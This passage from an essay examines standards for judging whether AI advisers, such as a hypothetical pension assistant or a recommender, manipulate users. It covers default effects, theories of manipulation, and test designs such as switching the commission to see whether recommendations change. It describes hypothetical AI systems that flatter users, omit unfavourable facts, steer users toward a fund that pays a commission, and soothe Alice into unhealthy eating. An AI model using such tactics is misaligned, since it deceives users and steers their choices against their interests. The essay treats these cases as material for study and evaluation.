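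A tester who can run experiments can also learn about default-followers by varying something that makes people more or less likely to follow the frame without changing what they want, such as time pressure or the complexity of the form. In the privacy example, suppose that a simpler form raises consent under opt-in from 40% to 45% and lowers consent under opt-out from 65% to 50%. The share of consistent choosers then rises from 75% to 95%. The additional 20 points are customers who followed the default on the complicated form but choose consistently on the simpler one. A quarter of them (5 points) prefer to consent, and the rest would rather keep their data private.

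### Recommendations and badges

Recommenders usually offer far more than two options and may promote several at once. *Frame-Dependent Random Utility* (Cheung and Masatlioglu, 2025) extends the analysis to this case. In its model, an option x is worth u(x) to a person, or u(x) + v(x) when it carries a recommendation, an endorsement or a "best-seller" banner. The extra value v(x) is never negative, and the person chooses the option with the highest total. People may differ in both u and v.

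A tester can check this simple model against sales figures alone. In one of Cheung and Masatlioglu's examples, 70% of customers choose product a when nothing carries a badge, 45% when only b or only c carries one, and 10% when both do. No population of customers who fit the model could produce these figures, even though it seems natural for customers to drift away from a as its rivals receive more promotion. A badge on b draws 25% of customers away from a, and so does a badge on c. Anyone who abandons a when both have badges must prefer the promoted b or the promoted c to a, so she would also have abandoned a when only that product had a badge. The two badges together can therefore draw away at most 50% of customers, leaving a with at least 20%.

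If a tester found such figures, she would know that the badges did more than make the promoted products look better. Perhaps two badges side by side make customers suspicious of any product without one. Even if the figures fit the model, she could not conclude that the badges were harmless, because v(x) can be the same whether a badge informs customers or misleads them.

### Two versions of the same advice

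The method also works for an adviser that can present the same facts in two ways. Suppose the pension assistant always gives the fees, past returns and risks of both funds. One version begins with the house fund and describes the outside fund by comparison, and the other begins with the outside fund. The tester assigns employees to a version at random and counts how many in each group pick the fund their version put second. From these counts she can estimate how many employees would choose the same fund under either version, which fund those employees prefer, and how many follow the presentation.

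By this standard, choices that change with the presentation are suspect. The tester can also run the same comparison on a plain form to find out whether the assistant makes choices more or less dependent on the presentation. If the assistant explains the funds well, fewer people's choices should depend on the order in which the funds appear.

This is harder in a conversation than on a form. A language model that starts from a different fund may mention different facts, so somebody has to check the transcripts. Users' questions also affect what they see. Dalton and Ghosal (2010), in *Decisions with Endogenous Frames*, contrast frames that come from outside, as Bernheim and Rangel, and Salant and Rubinstein, assume, with frames that arise within the decision itself. A chat has both kinds. The tester can randomise the assistant's instructions but not the whole conversation, so she should compare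 everyone who received one set of instructions with everyone who received the other, whatever they went on to discuss.

Monotonicity is also a less safe assumption here than in the pension study. Few people would refuse a pension just because their employer had enrolled them. But some people distrust a company's assistant and will avoid whatever it mentions first, and even a modest number of them would make the estimates much less precise.

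Separability is a more serious worry. An employee who hears about fees first may keep thinking about fees and come to care about them. If the assistant had started with the companies each fund invests in, she might have come to care about those instead. If people construct preferences as they decide, each version may give her a different preference that is really hers when she chooses. The presentation is then like the season in the hot chocolate example, and the tester has no single underlying preference to recover. The formula still gives a percentage for the consistent choosers. Goldin and Reck accept that someone who thinks inconsistent choosers have no preference worth counting can stop at that percentage.

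Separability can also fail because people take the presentation as advice. Goldin and Reck found some evidence against this in the pension study, where employees whom the firm had not enrolled automatically did not move their contributions towards the new default rate. This evidence offers little reassurance about AI assistants, because people consult them for advice.

The consistency assumption fails if the adviser misleads people in the same direction in both versions. Suppose the assistant always overstates the house fund's past return. Employees who believe the claim choose the house fund whichever version they see, and the method counts them as consistent choosers who prefer it. A very effective lie would improve the assistant's score, because fewer people would choose according to the order. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their method removes the effect of the frame under study and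 leaves every other bias in place. An extreme example in a 2008 chapter on the *principle of revealed preference* is a person who systematically chooses whatever makes him least happy. His choices are perfectly consistent, but an observer who inferred his preferences from them would get those preferences backwards.

The tester could add a version without the false claim. That would show how the claim affects choices, but the two versions would no longer present the same facts, so she would need some other standard to object to the claim.

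### Whether there is a preference to recover

Goldin and Reck's attempt to work out what default-followers want is an example of what economists and philosophers call preference purification. This means treating some of a person's conflicting choices as mistakes and reconstructing what she would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach implicitly models a human being as a rational agent with stable preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts how those preferences are expressed. They see no good psychological grounds for believing in such an agent.

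In one of their examples, an experiment with coffee mugs, some students had to say, for a range of amounts, whether they would rather have a mug or the money. Others received a mug first and had to say at which of the same amounts they would sell it. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, but the median valuation was $3.12 among those choosing and $7.12 among those selling. Psychologists can explain the gap by saying that losing a mug has more impact than gaining one, but this explanation gives no reason to call either valuation the true one and the other a distortion.

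Infante and colleagues make an exception for cases where the options have an objective ranking. When energy suppliers sell the same product at different prices, a household that pays more than the lowest price has made a mistake. Two funds that hold the same shares and differ only in their fees would be a similar case. Most of the choices people want advice on have no objective ranking.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we can often identify a person's purified preference without supposing that there is a rational agent inside him. Joe, for example, generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, which is enough to conclude that he would rather eat fruit than cake. Hausman also suggested eliciting preferences in experiments that present the options without bias.

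In their answer, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues fill in Joe's story. He also values small pleasures and thinks there is a place in life for spontaneity. In the cafeteria, hungry and looking at a prominent display of cakes, he weighs all this and chooses the cake. Later, in front of the mirror and no longer hungry, he regrets it. But if he had been short of money and had to settle for fruit, he might have regretted that instead. Asking Joe which setting brings out his true self does not help, because his answer may depend on where he is when we ask. Preference reversals also make it hard to say which experimental method would be unbiased.

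Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, tries to defend purification by distinguishing two notions of rationality. Procedural rationality means reasoning in the right way, which seems to require an inner agent to do the reasoning. Structural rationality requires only that a person's attitudes fit together. On the structural account, a person's purified preferences are those of a coherent version of her who otherwise differs from her as little as possible. For example, Joe intends to stay healthy and believes that this means choosing fruit, but he intends to eat cake. Replacing his intention to eat cake with an intention to eat fruit makes his attitudes fit together without assuming an inner agent.

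They would also fit together if he gave up on staying healthy, which is a single change too. Beck proposes using other evidence about what is good for people. Health usually is, so this evidence breaks the tie in favor of fruit. This approach is reasonable if the aim is to estimate Joe's welfare and his preferences are only one source of evidence about it. It helps a tester less if they chose this standard to avoid deciding what is good for people.

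Thoma makes a related objection to purification in general. Even if a rational person must have complete and consistent preferences, this implies only that she ought to settle her preferences. There may still be no fact about how she would settle them. Someone looking for a flat might choose a small, tasteful one with a short commute, then switch the next day to a large, tacky one close to nature. If nothing in her attitudes fixes how much space is worth how much commuting, neither choice was a mistake. An economist who calls one of the flats her true preference claims more precision than her attitudes support. The economist may well have good reasons to favour one option, such as health in Joe's case, but he is then no longer deferring to what the person wants. Thoma thinks that a ranking with gaps, like Bernheim and Rangel's, represents such people more faithfully.

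These objections weaken some parts of the method more than others. Goldin and Reck assume that every customer prefers one of the two options, including the 25% who follow the default. If some of them have no preference, it makes little sense to say that between 40% and 65% of all customers prefer to consent. The 53% figure is safer, because it describes people who would make the same choice under both policies. The standard can therefore still protect people, but only those whose choices are stable. This is a serious limitation, because people without settled preferences are probably the easiest to steer, and a company could steer every one of them towards its own fund without violating the standard.

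### Judging opportunities instead

Robert Sugden, one of the three critics, had already proposed an alternative that does not require people to have coherent preferences. In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), he judges economic arrangements by what people have the opportunity to choose, not by whether they get what they prefer. A set of options that contains everything in another set and more gives a person more opportunity, whatever she chooses and however often she changes her mind. If Joe eats cake today and fruit tomorrow, the criterion can be applied without working out which he really wanted.

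A tester who adopted this idea would check whether every fund that employees could choose before they had the assistant is still available, at the same price and with no more effort, instead of looking for a reference preference. The assistant would fail if it left the outside fund off its list or hid it behind three extra screens, but would pass if it only put the house fund first, even if half the employees chose that fund because of its position. Some cases would have no clear answer. For example, if the assistant added five funds and dropped one, neither the old set of options nor the new one would contain the other.

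The criterion is harder to apply to deception. An assistant that lies about the house fund's past returns doesn't remove any fund from the list or change its price. Yet an employee who believes the lie seems to have lost a real opportunity to compare the funds. If the tester counts that as a loss, she has to decide which statements take away an opportunity and which help people use it, and she cannot do that by counting options.

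## Judging how the influence works

The third standard applies to the method of influence, because an assistant can be dishonest even when choices are stable or the list of funds is unchanged. It forbids the assistant to bypass an employee's reasoning.

This standard is most attractive when no reference preference can be trusted. Suppose an employee had no view of the two funds before she asked the assistant, and the house fund is cheaper and suits her well. The assistant invents a scandal at the outside fund to make her pick the house fund. She ends up with a good pension and never finds out about the lie. Most people would still say the assistant wronged her, and they wouldn't need to know what she wanted beforehand.

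According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hardly any philosophers defend the view that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. In one of its examples, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, so a friend manipulates her into staying away. The friend may be justified on balance, but an honest way of helping her would have been better.

The standard also has a practical advantage, because testers can read a conversation but cannot observe preferences directly. They still need an account of which methods of influence are bad.

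### What makes a method bad

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally exploits a weakness in someone's decision-making, in a way that the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily discover. A nutrition label is not manipulative, because it influences shoppers openly and helps them think. Putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, because it relies on a bias that customers don't notice.

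Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, replies that some manipulation is open. In an example he takes from Anne Barnhill, a father who considers New York dangerous keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She knows what he is doing, but feels guilty and cancels the trip. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt to hide the tactic. But on their definition, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride manipulates her only if she doesn't see through it, even though he does the same thing either way. Klenk objects that whether manipulation occurs then depends on the victim. A pension company could reduce manipulation by teaching employees to spot its assistant's tricks, without removing any of the tricks.

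Noggle looks instead at the state of mind that the manipulator tries to produce. In his 1996 account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. This covers the daughter's guilt if it is excessive, but not nagging, which can wear a person down without deceiving her. In *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026) and a 2025 book, Noggle defends a broader theory, that manipulation is influence that works by inducing a mistake. Acting against one's own better judgement counts as a mistake. Whether nagging and peer pressure work that way is disputed.

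Theorists in this tradition also disagree about whose ideals count. The father sincerely believes that his daughter ought to feel very guilty, so he has not manipulated her if manipulation means inducing a state that the influencer regards as faulty, though he may have if it means inducing a state that really is faulty. The second definition is easier to apply to an AI system because the tester does not have to find out what the system believes. However, the tester then has to decide how much fear of a poor old age is reasonable.

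On Klenk's own account, manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and they are careless about whether their method reveals to her any reasons she has for doing so. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) calls this indifference, because "careless" wrongly suggested that manipulators are sloppy. It also defines indifference by what explains the choice of method, so that the term can apply to a system without intentions. In Klenk's example, YouTube's "watch next" feature may suggest an extremist video because people tend to keep watching, regardless of whether the viewer has a reason to watch it. Even sound arguments can be manipulative on this account, as when a politician argues rationally only because it wins votes and would switch to scaremongering if that worked better.

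This account counts many things as manipulation, including parents using whatever means work to get small children to put on their coats. Klenk suspects that such manipulation is often permissible, and he acknowledges the danger of classifying generative AI systems as manipulative too broadly. Susser and colleagues likewise allow that the cafeteria's arrangement could be justified. According to Sophie Gibert, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a tester who wants to show that a manipulative assistant also does wrong should look for some other right that it infringed. In the pension case, that might be a right to honest advice from someone who offers to advise.

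Nora Ammann's essay series *The Value Change Problem* starts from the premise that human values are malleable and that some changes in them are unobjectionable. Two people may both come to love jazz, one legitimately and the other illegitimately, so the legitimacy of the change cannot depend on whether loving jazz is good. Ammann proposes that it depends largely on how far each person directed the change herself. She warns that AI systems could also prevent legitimate changes. An assistant that remembers an employee as cautious and shows her only cautious funds for ten years could keep her from becoming comfortable with risk, even if it never lied to her or frightened her. It is hard to measure how far someone directed her own change, though, and nobody can direct a change without being influenced by other people.

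### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues identify four features that a definition of manipulation by AI might use and discuss how to measure each, but they do not settle on one definition.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. One way to find such incentives is to draw a causal influence diagram. Its nodes represent the system's decisions, features of its environment, and the reward that training is meant to maximise, and its arrows run from causes to effects.

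Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Evans and Kasirzadeh. At time x, a recommender observes a user's state s(x), shows her a post a(x) and receives a reward r(x), such as minutes spent reading. The post also affects what state she is in next time, and therefore the next reward:

a(x) → s(x+1) → r(x+1)

The system has an incentive to control the user's state because its action affects that state, which in turn affects its reward. The effect depends on which rewards it maximises. In an invented example, a calm post earns 5 minutes of reading today and leaves the user as she was, so she reads for another 5 tomorrow. An angry post earns only 4 minutes today but makes her more irritable, and tomorrow she reads for 10. A recommender that maximises each day's reward separately shows the calm post, because 5 is more than 4. One that maximises the two-day total shows the angry post, because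 14 is more than 10, even if nobody intends to make her irritable.

Designers can try to remove the incentive by penalising influence on the user's state, or hide it by having the system plan as if posts had no effect on her. But a diagram can mislead a tester. A system may never learn to act on an incentive that the diagram shows, or it may manipulate without one by imitating manipulative text in its training data. The result also depends on which nodes the tester draws. A program that chooses maths exercises is meant to change what students believe, and it earns its reward by doing so. If the diagram has a single node for "the user's state", it cannot distinguish teaching from making someone irritable.

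Intent is meant to separate systems that reliably pursue such an incentive from those that influence people by accident. It doesn't require consciousness. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define a system as intending an action if it performs that action, had alternatives, and expected none of them to serve its goals better. Kenton and colleagues suggest testing for something similar by changing what the action achieves and observing whether the behaviour adapts. If an assistant flatters employees who can still choose a fund, but stops when the choice is already final, the flattery was probably a means of affecting the choice. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition is difficult to apply to a language model because testers can't directly inspect its goals or its picture of the world. The behavioural test avoids this problem, but an assistant that learned flattery as a habit may flatter even employees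 whose choice is final. It would then appear not to intend any influence, even if training instilled the habit because flattery helps sell funds.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to influence her. Asking users about influence can miss some of it, and can also prompt them to report an influence they had not noticed. A tester could instead check how well users predict the assistant's behaviour. A user who correctly predicts that it will recommend the house fund even to people the fund suits badly has understood something important. But there is no agreement on what she must know for the influence not to count as covert. She may know that she is talking to an AI but not know about the commission, or know about the commission but not how it affects the answers.

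Carroll and colleagues nevertheless think that manipulation probably has to be covert. If a person knows about the influence and accepts it, they argue, she has been persuaded, and if she knows and doesn't accept it, she has been coerced. Klenk's examples make this doubtful. In one, a woman with no plans for children notices that advertisers have begun to show her baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She understands why and tries to ignore the ads, but begins to doubt her decision anyway. She hasn't accepted the influence, and nobody has coerced her, since all her options remain open.

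A tester can measure harm by asking whether the person would have been better off if the system had not acted as it did. That requires estimating what would have happened otherwise. For a recommender, the alternative might be random posts, posts in chronological order, a competitor's feed or no feed at all, and each gives a different answer. The tester must also decide which changes are bad. If users would have become more politically extreme without the recommender, keeping them moderate is a large effect but perhaps not a harm. People who hold the third standard can avoid most of these questions, because they object to bad methods even when nobody ends up worse off.

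### Coding, publicity and changed interests

A tester can turn these ideas into at least three tests of an actual assistant.

The most direct method is to read transcripts and count manipulative techniques. The evaluator writes a list of techniques, such as false urgency, flattery or an appeal to guilt, with definitions and examples. At least two people then mark each conversation without knowing which version of the assistant produced it, and the evaluator checks how often they agree. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, compared how often a model used such techniques under two sets of instructions. Both sets gave the model a hidden goal. The first also told it to use particular manipulative techniques. The second did not, and told it not to deceive participants or invent misinformation. The second condition is more informative about ordinary use because it measures how often a model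 with a hidden goal manipulates people without being told to.

Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of these techniques did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed. Counting the techniques is still useful if they are wrong even when they fail, but a count cannot show how many people they worked on. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, similarly argues that only empirical testing can show whether manipulative technology actually reduces people's autonomy. Coding for these techniques can also miss what an assistant leaves out, and it may flag a reasonable appeal to fear.

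The second test, publicity, is whether the adviser could openly state how it is influencing the user and why. The tester writes out the statement, for example "I mentioned the outside fund's worst year first because people who hear about a loss early tend to avoid the fund, and we earn more if you avoid it." If the company would not let its assistant say this, something is probably wrong. Klenk quotes a similar norm from Moti Gorin, under which people should not hide intentions that bear on the interests of those they deal with.

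Unlike a count of techniques, this test covers omissions. But openly manipulative people pass it, including the father in the New York example, and some innocent influence does badly on it. For example, a job applicant who wears a suit just for the interview, to look like someone who always dresses well, would rather not explain this to the interviewer. A tester should also separate the question of whether the adviser could state the method from the question of whether the method would still work once stated. Experiments on disclosure address the second question.

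The third test is whether the advice changes when the adviser's interest changes but the user's situation does not. Klenk suggests a similar comparison, between the method an influencer used and the one it would have chosen if it had aimed to reveal reasons. A tester can't observe the second method, but she can change the adviser's interest. She prepares two versions of the pension assistant with the same information about both funds, and tells one that the company earns a commission on the house fund and the other that it earns the same commission on the outside fund. The fees that employees pay stay the same. She then asks both versions the same set of employees' questions.

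Suppose the assistant recommends the house fund in 70% of conversations when that fund pays the commission, and in 45% when the outside fund does. Nothing about the employees differs between the versions, so the commission determined the recommendation in at least 25% of cases. The tester can establish this without knowing which fund was better for anyone. The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues had a similar design. It assigned sponsorship at random, so a title's sponsorship was no reason for a reader to want it.

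A system can pass this test and still be biased. If training has taught the assistant to favour the house fund whatever its instructions, both versions will recommend it equally often. To detect a bias that comes from training, the tester would need to compare two models with different training, which only the developer is likely to have. Failing the test also does not prove manipulation in every sense. The assistant might have declared its commission and then argued honestly for the fund that paid it. Klenk would probably still object, as he does to the politician, but Susser and colleagues might not.

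Developers have begun to write down standards of this kind. Akbulut and colleagues cite public documents from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI that refer to harmful manipulation or related ideas. Their own definition counts influence as manipulation only if it deliberately gets around a person's reasoning. This gives a tester a stated standard to apply, but she cannot establish intent by counting techniques. She also still has to test the model, because a developer's written standard is only evidence of how it wants the model to behave.

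### Three hard cases

If a 30-year-old employee says she will think about her pension later, an assistant might tell her about a retired woman who could not afford to heat her flat, frightening her into enrolling. Defining manipulation as any influence that works through something other than reasoning seems too strict, because it would count both this story and graphic warnings about smoking. On Noggle's account, the story is acceptable if the fear suits the risk, and on Klenk's, if the assistant chose it to show her a real reason to save. To judge whether the fear suits the risk, a tester needs to know more than what is in the transcript, including how likely someone in the employee's position is to end up poor and whether the story leaves her with roughly the right idea of that likelihood. The story would vividly convey a real risk if one in five such people ended up poor, but would mislead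 her if only one in five thousand did.

The second case is a form on which the house fund is already ticked, with a note: "We selected this fund because most people keep whatever we select." The company hides nothing, so it passes the publicity test and is probably not manipulating anyone under Susser and colleagues' definition. The tick still works because changing it takes effort. Carroll and colleagues give inertia and the effort of switching as the reasons why organ-donor registrations rise greatly when people must opt out rather than opt in. Under Klenk's account, the tick is manipulative if the company chose it only for its effect. Under Noggle's, it depends on whether the employee is making a mistake. If she has no view and leaves the box alone, it is hard to find one. If she has concluded that the outside fund is better but never gets round to changing the form, she is acting against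 her own judgement.

Defenders of nudges often reply that every form needs some default. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a man on a crowded train, who is bound to bump into other passengers but isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door on purpose. The example shows that inevitability is not an excuse, but it doesn't show that every deliberate default is wrong, because a company may choose one for its employees' benefit. By the changed-interest test, the company did not choose the default for its employees if it would move the tick to the outside fund as soon as that fund paid the commission.

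In the third case, the assistant says only true things. It tells an employee that the outside fund lost 18% in one bad year, but not that the house fund lost 24%. She concludes that the house fund is safer. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps another person from flying by telling her about real, recent crashes. The accounts largely agree about cases like this if the selection serves the adviser's purpose. The influence is hidden, it produces a false belief, and the facts were not chosen to reveal the employee's reasons.

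This case is hard to detect because a fact-checker will find no error and coders may find no technique. A tester also can't object to selection as such, because no employee wants to hear everything about both funds. She can ask employees afterwards which fund lost more in that year, and compare their answers with the record and with those of people who saw both figures. She can also switch the commission and check whether the 24% appears and the 18% disappears. If the assistant gives the same one-sided answer in both versions, she will see no change when she switches the commission, but the employees' answers will still show their false belief about the losses.

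## Letting users judge the influence on them

A tester will find it hard to decide how much fear of a poor old age is reasonable. She could instead use the fourth standard and let the employee who heard the frightening story decide. If two employees hear the same story, one may be grateful for the push and the other may resent it, and each employee's judgment is final for her own case.

Supporters of this view can accept that people are sometimes wrong about themselves. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, points out that economists can defer to a person's own view of her interests while admitting that she may be mistaken. They might do so out of respect for her autonomy, or because they doubt outsiders know better.

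Letting users judge the influence on them also respects people whose preferences change. An employee who was afraid of investing in shares may come to accept some risk after a few conversations with the assistant, and be pleased about it. A tester who held her to her original preference would object on her behalf to a change she likes. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that causal analysis alone can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, since a recommender may have caused both.

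### Better off, as judged by themselves

*Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) defends the best-known version of this standard, that a nudge should make people better off by their own judgement. Sunstein, a legal scholar, shares this view with the economist Richard Thaler, with whom he popularised nudging.

The standard is easiest to apply when people have clear prior preferences. In one of Sunstein's examples, a professor called Edna has long meant to join her university's pension plan but never got round to it. She is glad when the university starts to enrol everyone automatically. The standard is also fairly easy to apply to people with self-control problems. Ted wishes he had never taken up smoking and wants to stop. He quits because he cannot bear the graphic pictures that the government now requires on cigarette packets, and he is happy that he did.

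To estimate how many people are like Ted, Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70% said they did. Sugden replies that "any issue", large or small, is a very low bar, and that the question nudged respondents by first saying that many people believe they have such an issue. He would rather count how many people use tools to restrain themselves. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, gamblers used a button to lock themselves out of about 3,000 accounts a week. Even if no one used it twice, that is only about 6% of users in a year. This figure is probably too low, because some people with a problem never press the button, while the survey's figure is probably too high.

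The difficult case is when the nudge forms the preference. If Mary's employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, she likes it and doesn't want to switch. If her employer instead enrols her in an expensive plan with better cover, she likes that one too. Thomas is seriously ill and unsure about an operation. If his doctor advises him to have it and stresses how much he could lose without it, he agrees. If the doctor advises him to refuse and stresses what he could lose by having it, he follows that advice instead.

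Both of them approve of whatever happened, so their approval can't help anyone choose between the two nudges. In the pension case, suppose 90% of employees are glad of an assistant that favours the house fund, and 90% of a second group are glad of one that favours the outside fund. A company that published only the first figure would seem to have done well.

Sugden had objected that "as judged by themselves" has two readings. It may refer to people who admit to a self-control problem, which makes sense but covers fewer cases than defenders of nudging need. Or it may refer to purified preferences, and so to the inner rational agent that he and his co-authors reject. Sunstein answers that he never meant the standard to rebut the charge of paternalism. He accepts a mild paternalism about means, like that of a GPS device, which picks the route but not the destination. He also thinks it is often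 reasonable to suppose that people have prior preferences that bias or missing information stops them from satisfying. For Mary and Thomas, he concedes that somebody has to look directly at their welfare, or at what informed people pick when they have to choose actively. But he thinks the standard still narrows the options by excluding any nudge whose result people dislike.

In his rejoinder, Sugden doubts that Thomas will keep approving of the doctor's advice. Shortly before the operation, Thomas might read a medical website that uses the opposite frame and wish he had chosen differently. Like Joe's regret about the cake, Thomas's verdict on the advice may depend on his situation when he is asked.

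Sugden's worry seems to me a real problem for anyone who asks patients only once whether they approve of the advice. A tester can find out how serious it is by randomly assigning patients to read about either the benefits or the risks before they answer. If approval depends on which they read, it is mostly another framing effect. If approval is about the same in both groups, Sugden's worry has less force for that decision.

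Sunstein has since become more cautious about applying the standard to some choices. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) call it indeterminate for life-changing experiences, because people might be happy with whichever option they chose.

### Preferences about being changed

Franklin and colleagues try to separate permissible preference change from manipulation by looking at a person's meta-preferences, which are her preferences about her own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film and wish she didn't. She may also have a view about her future tastes. Ashton and Franklin, for example, write that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. She may also care how a change comes about. An employee might be happy to become bolder by learning about markets, but object to becoming bolder because an assistant flattered her.

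Under this proposal, a change can fail because the employee didn't want the new preference or because she didn't want to acquire it that way. Unlike a fixed list of bad techniques, this test can vary by person, since one employee may invite the assistant to frighten her into saving while another forbids it. An employee could also limit the pace of change. *Constructive Alignment* treats the caps on preference change described earlier as a meta-preference, so she might let the assistant make her bolder over a year but not in an afternoon.

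Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. If an employee vaguely wishes she were more adventurous but is terrified of losing her savings, the wish is a weak justification for moving her money into shares.

A system could ask for these meta-preferences before it does anything. Ashton and Franklin compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content before they watch it. They also suggest that a recommender show users what it has inferred about them. If it has inferred that a user loves 1970s musicals, she can say whether she recognises that taste or considers it an anomaly. The pension assistant could likewise tell an employee that it has classified her as cautious and ask whether she wants to stay that way.

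Consent means little, though, unless the system can predict how a recommendation will change the user, and it may not be able to. Telling an employee that she is cautious may itself make her feel more cautious. Ashton and Franklin expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary ones, since a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. This is plausible, but they only illustrate the claim and do not test it.

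### When to ask

Before an employee uses the assistant, a tester could ask her: "This assistant may make you more willing to take risks with your pension, partly by telling you stories about other savers. Do you want it to do that?" The assistant can't yet have shaped her answer. But she is judging an experience she hasn't had, and she may refuse something she would later value. Describing the influence precisely may also weaken it by warning her about it, but a broader question would get only vague permission.

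Afterwards the tester could ask the user, "Are you glad that the assistant influenced your choice in the way it did?" This is better than asking whether she is glad she chose the fund. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, notes that someone who wants to be the author of her own life, mistakes included, may be glad of a choice but not glad that somebody nudged her into it. But the influence may have produced the approval. A company that rewards its assistant for users' approval at the end also rewards it for changing users until they approve.

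The tester could also explain the influence first: "The assistant described the outside fund's worst year and left out the house fund's, which was worse. The company earns more when you choose the house fund. Knowing this, do you accept how it influenced you?" An employee who was glad a minute ago may well change her mind, and experiments that reveal an influence to participants can measure how often this happens. This is probably the most useful of the three questions when the assistant has hidden something. But the tester chooses the wording, and a hostile explanation will get more objections than a friendly one. An employee whose values have already changed will also judge the explanation by her new values.

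Some versions of the standard rely on what the user would say under ideal conditions, with all the evidence and no irrational thinking. Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, argues that regulators should presume in favour of people's choices about their own lives only when those choices are adequately informed and sufficiently free of bias. But then someone has to decide what counts as bias. In an example Pettigrew uses, a person pays £140 a month into his pension and a nudge would raise this to £200. He refuses because he cares very little about his retired self. If caring so little is irrational, his ideal counterpart would welcome the nudge, but if it is rational, the counterpart would object. Pettigrew thinks testers should nearly always use the person's own account of rationality.

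Thoma raises a different difficulty. If she knew everything publicly available, she might have no wish to read or learn, but that doesn't show whether she wants to read now. What an employee would want under ideal conditions has authority over her only if it comes from what she actually cares about.

### Alice and her assistant

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) motivate a formal model in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* with an example where a user's earlier and later answers conflict. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. She tells it to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food.

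Alice's assistant was trained with rewards for her future satisfaction. It learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well, so it does that and supports her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied and endorses what it did, but at the start she would have been horrified and called it manipulation.

The assistant fails if we ask the user to judge its influence beforehand, but passes if we ask her afterwards. Asking her again after explaining how it influenced her might settle the matter if it reassured her falsely and she is angry to find out. But if everything it told her was true and it only dwelt on the comforting parts, she may not mind and may still order a burger.

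There is a good reason to give the early Alice extra weight on the fast food: she foresaw the later request and asked for help resisting it, much like a gambler who locks his account. But her instruction covered *any* future request, so an assistant that followed it literally would refuse her a pizza even after her doctor had told her she was well.

The earlier verdict isn't always the wiser one, either. Carroll and colleagues also describe Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when he begins to use a therapy chatbot. A chatbot that served his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he was bound to question them later. Most of us side with the early Alice and the later Charlie, and I suspect we do so because of our views about health, which the standard was supposed to let us avoid relying on.

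Carroll and colleagues propose a cautious rule, which allows influence only if all of a person's possible selves consider it at least as good as having no assistant. The rule would probably let Alice's assistant find her healthy meals she enjoys, and would stop it from talking her out of her worries. They acknowledge that when the selves disagree enough, only an assistant that does nothing satisfies the rule.

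### Whose verdict counts

Pettigrew doubts that even approval both before and after a nudge is enough. He imagines someone who slightly prefers becoming a parent to remaining child-free, and would still prefer it after adopting a child. But adopting would make them value both lives far less than they do now. This person would approve of a nudge towards adoption at both times, yet it seems better for them to stay child-free and live with a slight regret.

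His solution is to treat a person as a group of past, present and future selves, and to let the present self choose on behalf of them all. Each self puts a value on a whole life, and the present self takes a weighted average. In Pettigrew's figures, the man values parenthood at 128 before adopting and at 12 afterwards, while he values the child-free life at 120 throughout if he stays child-free. If the present self counts three times as much as the future one:

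value of becoming a parent = ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99

This is less than 120, so the nudge is illegitimate. Under the full test, the averages must favour a nudge both before and after it happens.

To apply the same method to Alice with invented numbers, suppose she initially values a life of healthy eating at 80 and one of guilt-free fast food at 20. If she sticks to healthy food, she keeps valuing that life at 80, but if the assistant soothes her, she comes to value the fast-food life at 90. With the same weights, the fast-food life scores ¾ × 20 + ¼ × 90 = 37.5, well below 80, so the assistant fails. Her later values would need about 86% of the weight to reverse the result.

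However, if the soothed Alice valued her new life at 300, it would score 90 and the influence would count as legitimate. A system could therefore pass the test by making people extremely pleased with what it had done to them. Pettigrew lets the present self give no weight to a future self whose values it finds morally abhorrent, but liking burgers is not abhorrent. The test also requires measuring the satisfaction of two different selves on one scale, which probably no one could do.

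The weights are a problem too, because many people have never decided how much their future selves should count. In such cases, Pettigrew would permit a nudge only with strong evidence that the person would have set weights that favour it, because he thinks governments, and perhaps other actors with great power over people's lives, should not shape people's ends for them. That is a good reason to worry about a company whose assistant advises millions of people, but the worry is about the company's power, which a user's approval does not reduce.

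### Who shaped the meta-preferences?

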